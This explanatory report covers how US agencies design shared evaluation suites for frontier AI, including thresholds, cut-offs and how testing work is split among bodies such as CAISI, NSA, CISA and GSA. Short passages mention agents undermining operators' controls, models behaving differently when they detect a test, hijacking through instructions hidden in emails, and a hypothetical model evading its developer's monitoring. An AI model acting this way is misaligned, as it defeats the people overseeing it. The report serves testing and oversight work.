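# Government test suites for frontier AI models that serve several agencies and sectors

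## What government model testing is and who does it

In government model testing, public bodies measure what frontier AI models can do and how safely they do it. Frontier models are general-purpose models at or near the highest level of capability available at the time, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They answer questions and write text or code. They can also work as agents, running in a loop, using tools such as a web browser, and choosing their own next step. In the United States, most of this testing runs through a centre at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of unreleased models.

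An evaluation suite is a set of tests maintained as one product, together with the software, data and rules for running them and reporting the results. Many government offices want those results, but they need to know different things. A defence department asks whether a model would help an enemy break into its networks, while a health department may only want to know whether the same model can summarise a patient's record without inventing a diagnosis. The practical question is how far one suite can serve all these offices.

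### The parts of an evaluation

An evaluation starts from a task, which the model attempts under conditions that let someone judge the result. A single question or problem is a test item, and one attempt at it is a trial. Testers compare models using a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule.

Test software, which engineers often call a harness, gives the model its tasks, tools and limits and records what it does. Testers rarely write this software from scratch. Two existing packages, Inspect from the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute and Moonshot from Singapore, include many public benchmarks.

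Elicitation is the effort testers make, through prompts, tools and computing budget, to get a model's best performance. A model that fails when an instruction is badly worded may still be able to do the task. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, warns that weak elicitation hides a model's abilities, and that testers who tune too closely to their own test items get a score that will not hold up elsewhere.

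Scoring can be as simple as matching a multiple-choice letter. For open answers, testers write a short list of score levels with criteria for each (a rubric), which people or a second AI model then apply. Testers then report the score with the conditions that produced it. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which introduced a draft guide in January 2026, divides the process into three stages: setting objectives and choosing benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. Smith reported in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (2026) that automated benchmarks work best where tasks are structured, verifiable and stable over time, and less well where the answer is a matter of judgement or a person takes part.

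### One test item, from draft to score

In a hypothetical case, a benefits office wants to know whether a model can explain eligibility rules to claimants in plain words. Under one rule, a person who works fewer than 16 hours a week may claim unless they have more than $6,000 in savings, not counting their own home.

Following the Network's guidance, the testers first write down what they mean to measure, such as "an accurate and complete summary of one rule, in under 80 words, for a reader with no legal training", and what they leave out, such as advice to a particular person. The item consists of the rule, the instruction to the model and a rubric. A summary earns two marks if it has all three conditions right, one if it omits the exception for the home but misstates nothing, and none if it contains an error that could turn an eligible person away. Someone who runs the scheme checks the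 rubric.

The office has 200 such items. The testers set aside 4 for experiments by hand, 146 for tuning the prompt and settings, and 50 for the final run. This fits the Network's rule of thumb, which is 2 to 5 items for experiments, 70–80 per cent for tuning and 20–30 per cent for the final run. The savings rule is among the final 50, and nobody looks at it during tuning. A prompt tuned on the final items would be fitted to those items, and the Network counts a breach of this separation among the most common and most consequential mistakes in elicitation.

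The testers find that the model keeps exceeding the word limit on the tuning items, so they reword the instruction and record the change and its effect. Then they freeze the settings: the model version, the company that serves it, the temperature (how random its word choices are), the reasoning effort (how much work the model does before it answers), and whether safeguards are on. They also cut off internet access, because the office's own plain-language leaflet may be online and the model could copy it.

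In the final run, the software sends the savings rule to the model five times because answers vary even at a temperature of zero. A second model marks the five summaries against the rubric, and staff mark a sample by hand to check that its marks agree with theirs. If three of the five summaries earn full marks, the mean success rate is 0.6. Under another common rule, pass@5, the item counts as solved if any of the five attempts succeeds, so the score is 1. The office wants the mean because a claimant reads only one summary, while an analyst worried about a determined user trying repeatedly would want pass@5.

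If the mean score over all 50 items is 0.82 and the standard deviation of the item scores is 0.30, the standard error is 0.30/√50, or about 0.042, and the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from roughly 0.74 to 0.90. A tester reads the failed transcripts before anyone reports this result, in case the marking model has penalised "your house" where the rule uses "home". The report gives the score and interval, the version of the test, the settings and the exclusions. It should also describe the failures, because an office that sees only "82 per cent" cannot tell whether the model occasionally omits an exception or invents savings limits.

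### Four things to measure

The benefits item measures capability, meaning what a model can do when testers get good work out of it. Most government tests of cyber, chemical and biological risk also measure capability, but on more dangerous tasks, where refusals interfere with the measurement. If refusals count as errors, a model that declines nine in ten chemistry questions will score poorly even if it could have answered them. NIST says that developers therefore often supply reduced-safeguard models, which have some or all of their safeguards removed.

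Testers also measure uplift, which is how much better people do a task with a model than with the resources they would otherwise have. An uplift study compares people who have the model with people who have, for instance, only an internet search. If testers use only what a person already knows as the baseline, they credit the model with help that a search engine would have given anyway. Uplift testing practices are still new, and NIST opened a first draft guide, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), for comment only in November 2026.

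Propensity is what a model tends to do unasked. An agent that processes claims might stop when it meets a locked database, or it might look for a way round the lock. Capability scores tell testers little about this, since a very capable model may misbehave less often than a weaker one. Propensity is a practical concern for agencies. ExecutiveGov describes ten voluntary practices from NIST and two US security agencies for incidents in which agents undermine their operators' controls without being told to. Propensity is hard to test because a model's behaviour can change when the input contains signs of a test. The Network adds that a model may react to these signs without mentioning them, so a low rate of misbehaviour in a test is weaker evidence than it seems.

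Safeguards are the refusals, filters and monitoring that limit what users can get from a model. Testers attack these safeguards to see how well they hold, and they use much the same method to test an agent's resistance to hijacking, where an attacker hides instructions in an email or file that the agent will read. In slides from March, NIST (2026) described a system that searches automatically for such attacks and measures how much effort a successful one takes. NIST built it because security benchmarks often overestimate how well a model withstands an attacker who adapts. A safeguard score therefore always depends on the skill and patience of the attackers in the test.

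DualChem, a chemistry benchmark that Scale AI built with NIST's testing centre, shows why capability and safeguards need separate figures. It has 600 questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* gives Scale's own results for roughly 30 frontier models, which were about 50 per cent accurate overall, with the best reaching about 67 per cent. Models also answered most of the questions they had recognised as potentially dual-use. Accuracy helps show what a chemist with bad intentions could learn from a model, while the rate of answering helps show whether safeguards would prevent it.

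The remaining measure is how well a model does a job that an agency wants done. The benefits test measures part of this, but a caseworker has to find the right rule, apply it to a muddled set of facts and explain the decision to someone who is upset. NIST's plan for its ARIA programme (Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI) separates model testing, which confirms claimed abilities, from field testing, which examines the good and bad effects of a system in ordinary use. Measuring job performance requires something close to field testing, which costs more because it needs real users and real workflows.

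### The bodies involved

The centre at NIST began as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 the Secretary of Commerce re-established it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and by October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Most of its published tests carry the name CAISI, which is still the most convenient label for the office under all three names. According to NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, its remit is to be the industry's main contact in government for testing, to lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, and to assess both American and foreign models.

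CAISI chairs the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), which brings together specialists from other agencies for joint tests and risk assessments. More than ten other agencies were taking part by May 2026, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. They include two that are often involved in this field, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The NSA is the Defense Department's signals-intelligence and cybersecurity agency and has its own centre for AI security. CISA, part of the Department of Homeland Security, helps civilian agencies and the operators of power grids, hospitals and other essential services defend their networks.

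The General Services Administration (GSA) buys goods and services for the whole federal government and runs USAi, a platform on which agencies can try out models. It is interested in how well models do agency work. FedScoop's *GSA, NIST team up to evaluate AI before agency deployments* describes an agreement under which CAISI helps GSA choose and interpret benchmarks and test models "within real federal workflows".

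The closest counterpart to CAISI outside the United States is the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests frontier models and publishes its methods, including an elicitation protocol. The two have a formal agreement and, according to NIST, have worked together. Both take part in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which develops shared measurement methods. Nine countries and the European Union set up the network in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes.

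Recent US federal documents also use "super intelligence", or SI, to mean AI. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an order, published by the White House as *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). Its text, printed in full in the Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, requires federal agencies to use the new term in letters, websites, reports and policy documents. The order gives SI the same scope as the existing legal definition of artificial intelligence, so an "SI evaluation" is an AI evaluation. MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* notes that agencies need not revise older documents, so both terms will appear in federal documents for years. Researchers have long used "superintelligence" for a hypothetical AI that surpasses people at every task. The federal term does not imply that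 such a system exists, but readers may confuse the two meanings, as Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) anticipated.

### Why agencies would share tests, and why it is hard

An agency can rarely answer its own questions with another agency's test. GSA has little use for the finding that a model with reduced safeguards solves hard hacking exercises, because no civil servant will use that version. NSA learns nothing about attacks on networks from how well a model handles benefits rules. Agencies' needs differ even within a single subject, as the two halves of the DualChem result suggest.

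If every agency tried to build its own test suite, they would face shortages of both expertise and access to models. Few people can write a sound test in a field such as virology or grid control and also run an AI model properly. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* argues that no existing federal institution has the flexibility, scale and technical depth the work requires. That claim is part of its case for a new laboratory, so it should be read with some caution, but ten agencies recruiting separately from the same small pool would do little to ease the problem. Access to unreleased models is also scarce, and developers have good reason to limit how many offices hold a version without safeguards.

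Secret test data may be the hardest thing to duplicate. If a model's training data included test items or near copies of them, its score partly reflects memory, a problem called contamination. Testers usually guard against this with sequestered data, which they hold and model developers never see. Experts take months to write each set, and every additional office that handles it is another place it can leak from.

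One compromise is to split the suite into a common core of tests whose results every participating agency uses and sector modules that each add tests for one field, such as health care or banking. CAISI already describes itself as a "central hub" for testing across agencies, and NIST says one goal of TRAINS is to pass findings to national-security partners for use in their own work. Such a hub saves others from repeating a test, but the test may still be irrelevant to them.

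Anyone designing a shared suite must decide who tests, what they measure and who sees the results, and each choice limits the others. CAISI leads unclassified work, but Executive Order 14409 relies on a classified threshold for cyber capability, so some of the testing needs staff with security clearances however the agencies divide the work. The choice of measures determines which version of the model the testers need, and therefore what they must request from its developer. The developer needs transcripts of failed tests to repair a safeguard, and a hospital deciding whether to buy the model would like to read them too, but those transcripts can contain both secret test items and a working method of attack.

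## Which decisions the tests must serve, and where to set thresholds

A test is useful to an agency only if some plausible result would change what the agency does. Before writing any test items, the designers of a shared suite should therefore ask each agency what it must decide and by when, what its options are, and which results would change its choice.

Governments sometimes test models without tying the tests to a decision. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that CAISI had only a peripheral part in two American decisions of 2026: the export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the delay and later approval of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. CAISI staff apparently ran tests days before the government blocked the Anthropic models, but the results made little difference. The article, which relies partly on unnamed sources, attributes CAISI's limited influence to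 the fact that nobody in the government or at the companies has a legal duty to heed its findings.

### Five users and their decisions

| User | Decision | Measure it needs | Precision | Deadline | Can another user share the measure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security agency judging a model before release | Whether to press for stronger safeguards or a delay, and who gets early access | Highest capability of a reduced-safeguard model; separately, how hard the safeguards are to defeat | Enough to place the model on one side of a threshold, with very few misses | Before release | Yes: the cyber-defence agency can use the capability results. No: the buyer cannot |
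| Buyer choosing between models | Which model to buy for a given job | Job performance and cost of the version on sale, with its safeguards on | Enough to separate close rivals | The contract timetable, and again when the vendor changes the version | Partly: the sector regulator can use the error rates as a guide |
| Sector regulator applying existing law | Whether a firm's use of a model meets a duty the law already imposes | Error rates of the finished product on the regulated task, for each group of people it affects | Enough to survive a legal challenge | Approval or inspection date; at once after an incident | Partly: the buyer can use the results if it is buying the same product |
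| Cyber-defence agency preparing operators | What operators should fix first, and which defensive tools they should get | Kinds of attack the model can carry out, on which systems and at what cost | Rough on the overall level, exact on the type of attack | Before attackers have a comparable model | Yes: the security agency can use the same test runs |
| Economic ministry tracking foreign models | Whether to change trade, investment or research policy | Capability and cost of foreign and domestic models on identical tests | Consistent from one round to the next | Regular, for example quarterly, and after a major release | No: results from reduced-safeguard models would distort the comparison |

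The National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) can use the same test runs, but they need different reports. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026, brings both agencies into one process. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray, the NSA leads the classified cyber benchmark, while CISA is to widen access to security services for operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. The NSA wants to know whether a model crosses a capability threshold. A water company can't use that result, but it could act on a warning that a model can break into a particular make of remote-access software in an afternoon.

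The buyer and the sector regulator both want error rates on real tasks, but they evaluate different things. A buyer such as GSA compares models that many offices might use, while a bank regulator examines a product that one bank has built around a model, with its own instructions, data and staff checks. The regulator can use the buyer's figures to decide where to look, but not to determine whether the finished product complies with the law.

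The ministry's main difficulty is comparing models fairly. NIST lists a clear understanding of "the state of international AI competition" among the purposes of CAISI's agreements with American developers. A foreign developer is unlikely to hand over a version without safeguards, so the ministry must compare publicly available versions. Otherwise refusals would lower only the foreign scores. The pre-release security scheme may not help much, because Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security*, citing Politico, describes vetting that covers only top-tier models from US developers.

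Deadlines rule out some tests. Under the order's voluntary scheme, a developer gives the government up to 30 days with a new model before releasing it to "trusted partners" such as infrastructure companies. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists too short a review as a possible gap in the scheme. OpenAI's evaluation of its Astra model gives some idea of how long testing can take. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company could not rule out that Astra had reached OpenAI's highest cyber level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed on 1 September that it had. The further evaluation took OpenAI 25 days with full access to its own model.

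A government team with 30 days therefore needs tests that are ready to run when the model arrives. An uplift study that recruits and trains volunteers will rarely fit in that time, so its results would have to inform a later decision, such as whether to restrict access after release.

### Kinds of threshold

A threshold is a level of capability or risk at which an agency has said it will act, for example when a model lets an amateur make a nerve agent. Testers cannot observe this directly, so they choose a cut-off, a test score that stands in for the threshold.

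The developers' own safety frameworks offer the most detailed examples. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July, and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) reached version 3.1 in April. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is older, and by August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting it, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. A government cannot simply adopt one of these frameworks. For example, OpenAI and Google set levels for cyber-attack, but Anthropic's table of thresholds has no row for it.

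An absolute level is defined by what a model can do. In OpenAI's framework, a model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if, with tools, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world systems without human intervention. It also qualifies if it can devise and carry out new attack strategies against hardened targets when given only a broad goal. An absolute level doesn't change as models improve, so agencies can compare results from different years. But someone has to decide how many systems count as "many", and once most new models pass the level, a security agency can no longer use it to identify which of them deserve attention.

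Other thresholds compare a model with what people could already use, but companies use different baselines. OpenAI asks how much a model helps a novice make known biological or chemical weapons compared with the tools available in 2021. Google's baseline for misuse is a world without generative AI. Anthropic's threshold for new kinds of weapons gives a world with only the best AI models of 2023 as an example baseline. A model could therefore cross one company's threshold but not another's, even if the companies agree on what it can do.

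All three baselines are fixed. Google also considers a moving baseline, the models already publicly available, when it decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It reasons that releasing its own model probably adds little risk if a similar model with few safeguards is already public. That may be true of each release, but small increases in risk can add up. Suppose an agency acts only when a model raises novices' success rate by at least five percentage points over the best public model, and each of five successive releases raises it by three. No release triggers action, but together they raise the success rate by 15 points. An uplift study can detect this total increase if it includes both a group without AI and a group using the best public model.

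Anthropic allows arguments from a moving baseline, but when one plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the risk report. Anthropic has also promised to acknowledge when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if its own share of the total is small.

Thresholds for weapons usually also specify a kind of person. One Anthropic threshold covers models that significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons with the potential for catastrophic damage. Its threshold for new weapons requires the model to replace a world-leading specialist on a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes. Testers can easily find volunteers with science degrees for an uplift study.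 There may be only hundreds of such specialists, though, and testers could hardly recruit a useful sample of them, so evidence about the higher threshold will probably come from a handful of experts judging the model's work.

Some triggers depend on the pace of change. Anthropic considers its threshold for automated AI research met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. It also considers the threshold met if it observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at double the earlier rate, making two years' progress in one, plausibly because AI is doing much of the research, and the trend points to further acceleration. For example, if computing power and algorithmic efficiency each grew threefold in a normal year, the combined gain would be ninefold, and doubling the rate would make it 81-fold. OpenAI's equivalent is a model generation's worth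 of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months.

In November 2026 Anthropic said in an amendment to its share prospectus that it had crossed its threshold, based on expected future models and its overall rate of progress (Zinner 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). A day earlier, in the system card for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, the company had judged that this model did not meet the threshold, though it called the assessment uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since the system card concerns a single model and the prospectus concerns the direction of the company's research.

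A government cannot check a trigger like this by testing models one at a time. It would need a series of results from stable tests and the developer's own records of its research progress. Even Anthropic, the developer, has found the idea hard to define, and reworked its definition in April and again in July. Trend triggers are better suited to slower decisions, such as a ministry's quarterly review or an agency's choice of how often to test. Google, for instance, may test more often if rapid progress reduces its safety margin.

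### One composite score or a profile

A composite score combines results from several fields into one number, usually a weighted average, while a profile reports them separately. For example, a hypothetical model A might score 90 in cyber-attack, 30 in chemistry and 60 in office work, while model B scores 60 in all three. With equal weights, both have a composite of 60. A security agency with a cyber-attack cut-off of 80 needs to know that model A exceeds it, but the composite doesn't show this.

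The composite also hides how much the ranking depends on the weights. Model A rises to 67.5 and beats model B if cyber counts double, but falls to 52.5 and loses if chemistry does. The developers' frameworks avoid this problem by setting separate levels for each field. Astra's cyber result was enough to call for stronger safeguards, and a low biology score would not have offset it.

The economic ministry still has good reason to want a composite score, because it needs a single scale to tell whether foreign models have gone from a year behind to six months behind. Applying Anthropic's doubling rule requires something similar, since the rule refers to progress in "aggregate" capabilities. A ministry can reduce the danger of a composite by keeping the weights fixed between rounds and showing the separate scores beside the total.

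Profiles can also miss dangers that come from a combination of abilities, because separate scores do not show whether a model can combine them in a single task. OpenAI gives the example of a model that is strong in cyber operations and can act for long periods without direction. Such a model might get past the company's own monitoring. A suite that reports a profile therefore needs some tasks that require several abilities at once.

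A long profile also produces more false alarms. If ten scores each have a 5 per cent chance of wrongly exceeding their cut-offs, and the errors are independent, a model that is below every threshold has a 40 per cent chance of setting off at least one false alarm. The agency can raise the cut-offs to compensate, but it will then miss more models that are above a threshold.

### What happens when the cut-off moves

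Suppose developers release 20 frontier models in a year, of which 4 are above a security threshold. The test catches 90 per cent of those 4 and wrongly flags 15 per cent of the other 16. On average it flags 6 models a year, 3.6 correctly and 2.4 wrongly, so 60 per cent of its flags are right. It misses 0.4 models a year, or one every two and a half years. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one miss in a given year is about a third (1 − 0.9⁴ = 0.34).

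To work out the effect of a different cut-off, assume that scores in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10, and that models below the threshold average 50. The two error rates then imply a cut-off of 60.4 and an average of 73.2 for models above the threshold. With those curves fixed, other cut-offs give these results:

| Cut-off | Share of models above the threshold that the test catches | Share of the rest that it wrongly flags | Flags a year | Share of flags that are right | False alarms a year | Misses a year |
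|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | 97% | 31% | 8.8 | 44% | 4.9 | 0.14 |
| 60.4 | 90% | 15% | 6.0 | 60% | 2.4 | 0.40 |
| 65 | 79% | 7% | 4.2 | 75% | 1.1 | 0.83 |
| 70 | 62% | 2% | 2.9 | 87% | 0.4 | 1.50 |

Moving the cut-off reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Reducing both requires a better test, such as one with more items and therefore less sampling error. For a given test, the choice of cut-off depends on how many false alarms an agency would accept to avoid one miss. Lowering the cut-off from 60.4 to 55 adds about 2.5 false alarms a year and prevents about 0.26 misses, so it is worth doing if a miss is at least ten times as bad as a false alarm.

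A security agency will usually think a miss is much worse than that. A false alarm takes up some weeks of expert time and perhaps delays a release, while a miss could put a powerful means of attack in public hands, so the agency would choose a cut-off of 55 or lower. Suppose a buyer uses the same flag to drop models from its catalogue. Each false alarm deprives it of a good product and some price competition. A miss harms it less than it harms the security agency, because civil servants will use the version with safeguards on and the buyer can withdraw it later. If the buyer thinks a miss is only twice as bad as a false alarm, the best of the four cut-offs is 65. The two agencies can share the score, but a shared pass or fail would suit at most one of them.

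The share of flags that are right also depends on how many models are above the threshold. If only 1 of the 20 were above it, 24 per cent of the original test's flags would be right. If 10 were, the figure would be 86 per cent. A run of false alarms may therefore mean that dangerous models are rare that year rather than that the test has got worse.

An agency can do better by treating a flag as a reason to examine the model more closely. Google's framework sets "alert thresholds" designed to go off before a model reaches the critical level, and an alert leads to a closer assessment involving experts. In the example, suppose the agency screens at 55 and then examines the 8.8 flagged models using a method that confirms 95 per cent of those truly above the threshold and wrongly confirms 10 per cent of the rest. It would confirm about 4.2 models a year, 88 per cent of them correctly, and miss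 0.33. The share of correct confirmations and the number of misses are both better than for the single test at 60.4. The gain depends on the second examination making different mistakes from the first, and it cannot catch a model that the first screening missed.

Nobody knows which models are truly above the threshold, so the agency has to estimate its error rates. It should examine a few unflagged models as closely as the flagged ones, because examining only flagged models would reveal false alarms but not misses.

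### Fixed thresholds or expert judgement

Fixed thresholds let everyone know in advance what a result will lead to. Developers can plan for them, and an official would have to break a rule to exempt a favoured company's model. The American cyber scheme is less predictable. The director of the NSA makes the final decision on whether a model is a covered frontier model, using classified criteria, and Ropes & Gray warns that developers may not know beforehand whether their models qualify. The White House completed its wider testing framework in August 2026 but did not release it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

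Certainty about the rules would matter more if governments gained stronger powers. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed mandatory testing and regulators who can block releases and even internal training, as Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. A company facing a ban would have a strong claim to know the rule before it trained the model.

The case for judgement is that tests go out of date quickly. Anthropic named its tests in advance until October 2024. It said it stopped because predefined tests can miss new risks or set off alarms well below the level of real concern, and because its most accurate tests changed too often for its board to approve each one. Its policy page still includes an admission from 2024 that it had already replaced the autonomy tasks named in its policy with ones it thought better, although the policy could be read as requiring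 an amendment first (Anthropic, 2026).

Relying on judgement makes assessments more subjective and harder for outsiders to check. In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for AI research, but said that ruling this out with confidence required assessments "more subjective than we would like". The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticises OpenAI's 2025 framework for not going into the details of the capability tests behind its thresholds.

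Developers can also change fixed rules under pressure. OpenAI's 2025 framework required it to halt development of a model at the Critical level until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI announced a rewrite of that framework in August, between its preliminary and final findings on Astra. The new version may well be stricter, but OpenAI can change the rules it has to follow. Some developers never tied a threshold to a halt. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve developers whose policies include accountability measures but only eight whose policies include conditions for halting development.

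It makes sense for a shared government suite to fix the consequences of a result and the burden of proof, while letting experts change the tests. Anthropic's 2024 rule required an affirmative case that a model was far enough below the threshold, so doubt counted against the model. OpenAI treated Astra in much the same way in August. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI had not yet classified the model as Critical, but it paused any work on Astra that did not meet its stricter security requirements.

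If a model scores above a low cut-off, a security agency could automatically begin a closer examination with a set deadline and keep precautions in place until a named official is satisfied. The official could overrule the tests in either direction but would have to give written reasons that the other agencies can read. A buyer needs a simpler process and can publish a minimum score for each job, then let its own staff choose among the models that pass.

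## Dividing the work among agencies

A shared test suite involves five tasks: writing the tests, running them, guarding the secret data, deciding what to do about the results, and paying for the work. One office could do all five, but expertise is scarce, and people who can test models seldom have the power to act on what they find. Governments can divide the tasks among agencies in several ways.

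| Arrangement | Who writes the tests | Who runs them | Who holds secret data | Who decides | Who pays | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One central laboratory | Its own staff | Its own staff | The laboratory | Usually ministers or other agencies | One central budget | Produces results that no agency asked for; one budget cut stops all testing |
| A central body that convenes specialists | Specialists from member agencies, with the centre's testers | Joint teams | The centre, or the agency that wrote the items | Each agency for itself | Members lend staff and facilities; the centre pays for the rest | Members recall their people when busy; nobody has to act |
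| Leadership by security agencies | Staff with clearances | Staff with clearances, in classified facilities | The security agency | The head of the security agency | Security budgets | Outsiders cannot find mistakes; civilian needs come last |
| Each sector's regulator | The regulator | The regulator, or the firms it supervises | Each regulator separately | The regulator, under existing law | The regulator or the firms | Repeats the same work with uneven skill |
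| Outside assessors under contract | The assessor, to an agency's specification | The assessor | The assessor, under contract | The agency | The agency, or the developer | Favours whoever pays; adds a step |

Governments often combine these. CAISI, for example, runs tests of its own and also convenes other agencies.

### A central laboratory or separate regulators

Around the start of 2022, before ChatGPT was released, the Institute for Progress, a think tank, proposed that NIST run a single federal testbed for AI systems that agencies buy to serve the public. An agency would send NIST each system with information about its purpose, its training data and the people it affects. NIST's team would test it and return a "report card", and specialists from GSA could help with the work. Because the uses of AI differ so much, the team would choose tests case by case instead of using a uniform set.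 Choosing case by case would suit an office with one chatbot to check, but it gives up the main benefit of a shared suite, which is that several agencies can compare the same results.

The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) has a more ambitious plan for a laboratory under the Commerce Department. It would be a federally funded research and development centre. Such centres work for a government agency over many years but hire and pay outside civil-service rules. FAS favours this structure in large part because of pay. New PhDs who join AI companies often earn twice the limit on most government salaries, and senior researchers earn five times the limit or more. A small version of the laboratory might cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year. For a larger one, FAS cites Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, which has about 700 staff and an annual budget of about $130 million.

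A laboratory that the government announced today would open too late to test any of the models now awaiting release. Recent centres of this kind took about 18 months to set up after the first announcement, and the National Cybersecurity centre, which MITRE runs for NIST, took 17 months from first notice to final contract.

Sector regulators, by contrast, already have legal powers and know their industries, and some run their own tests. The Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* gives the example of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which crashes cars into walls with dummies inside, publishes the data and sets national standards. The same agency writes the test, runs it and decides how to act on the results. Crash tests work partly because cars of a given model are much alike, and so are the walls they hit.

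The performance of AI products depends more on where they are used. The Institute for Progress cites research on Food and Drug Administration-approved medical devices that use AI to detect a collapsed lung. The researchers found high accuracy at one clinical site and worse results at a second with different patients. A health regulator can find such a problem because it knows which patients to include in a test. It is much less likely to have staff who can tell whether an AI agent failed because it lacked the ability or because the prompt was poor.

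Every regulator would also face the same measurement problems. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher on agent evaluation, told the Associated Press that older methods check only whether an agent booked the right flight, so they miss a serious mistake made along the way. A bank regulator has the same problem with an agent that moves money. It makes more sense for a central body to work out how to record and score an agent's steps, and for regulators to adopt that method and focus on the finished product and its users.

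### The TRAINS Taskforce

TRAINS is the main American attempt to bring specialists to a central body without moving them into it. CAISI announced the taskforce on 20 November 2024. NIST lists founding members from four departments:

- The Defense Department, including the NSA and the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which promotes the use of data and AI across the department.
- The Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories: Argonne, Brookhaven, Idaho, Lawrence Berkeley, Lawrence Livermore, Los Alamos, Oak Ridge, Pacific Northwest, Sandia and Savannah River.
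- The Department of Homeland Security, including CISA.
- The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the medical research agency within the Department of Health and Human Services.

The taskforce covers nuclear and radiological security, chemical and biological security, cybersecurity, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities. Its members agreed to lend expertise, facilities and other resources, develop new tests together, and carry out joint risk assessments and red-teaming, in which testers act as attackers. By May 2026, more than 10 agencies were taking part, according to NIST.

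CAISI's 2026 agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI allow evaluators from other agencies to take part through TRAINS, according to *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026). A virologist from NIH could therefore write questions and judge answers while CAISI's engineers run the model. NIH would not need to negotiate its own contract with the developer, and the developer would not have to send a model with reduced safeguards to a dozen offices.

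TRAINS was built for national security, though, and its founding members included no bank regulator or purchasing agency. NIH can judge whether a model's biological capabilities are dangerous, but it does not approve medical products. A suite that also serves hospitals, banks and buyers would need either a wider taskforce or a second group. One reason for a second group is that bank examiners don't need to discuss nerve agents and may lack the clearance to do so. CAISI's separate agreement with GSA on choosing models for agency work is already a small step toward including buyers.

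Members also keep their own powers and priorities. If a joint assessment found that a model could help someone attack a power grid, the Energy Department and CISA would each decide how to respond. The founding announcement describes shared research and testing but no duty to act on the findings. Agencies that share a test suite could correct this without new legislation if each promised to answer any serious finding in writing within, say, ten days.

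### Section 3 of Executive Order 14409

President Trump chose security agencies to lead on cyber capability. Section 3 of Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), puts the Treasury secretary in charge alongside the defence secretary, acting through the director of the NSA, and the homeland security secretary, acting through the director of CISA. They had 60 days, until 1 August 2026, to develop the classified cyber benchmark and the threshold for a covered frontier model.

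The national cyber director, the president's assistant for science and technology, and the commerce secretary, acting through the director of NIST, have only a right to be consulted. The order does not mention CAISI, the government's main testing centre. CAISI can advise on the benchmark through the director of NIST, its parent agency, but has no vote on it. Some news reports have blurred this distinction. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*, for example, lists NIST among the agencies that build the benchmark.

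The director of the NSA makes the final determination after consulting the national cyber director, the science assistant, the director of CISA and other defence officials. NIST and the Treasury are not on this shorter list. The wording is a little loose, because "such a determination" follows a phrase about setting the threshold. Read strictly, it could mean that the NSA director sets the threshold and someone else may apply it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) and Hickok's *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (2026) both take the sentence to cover the decision on each model as well. This is probably the working interpretation, because the order otherwise leaves that decision to "the Federal Government" without naming an office.

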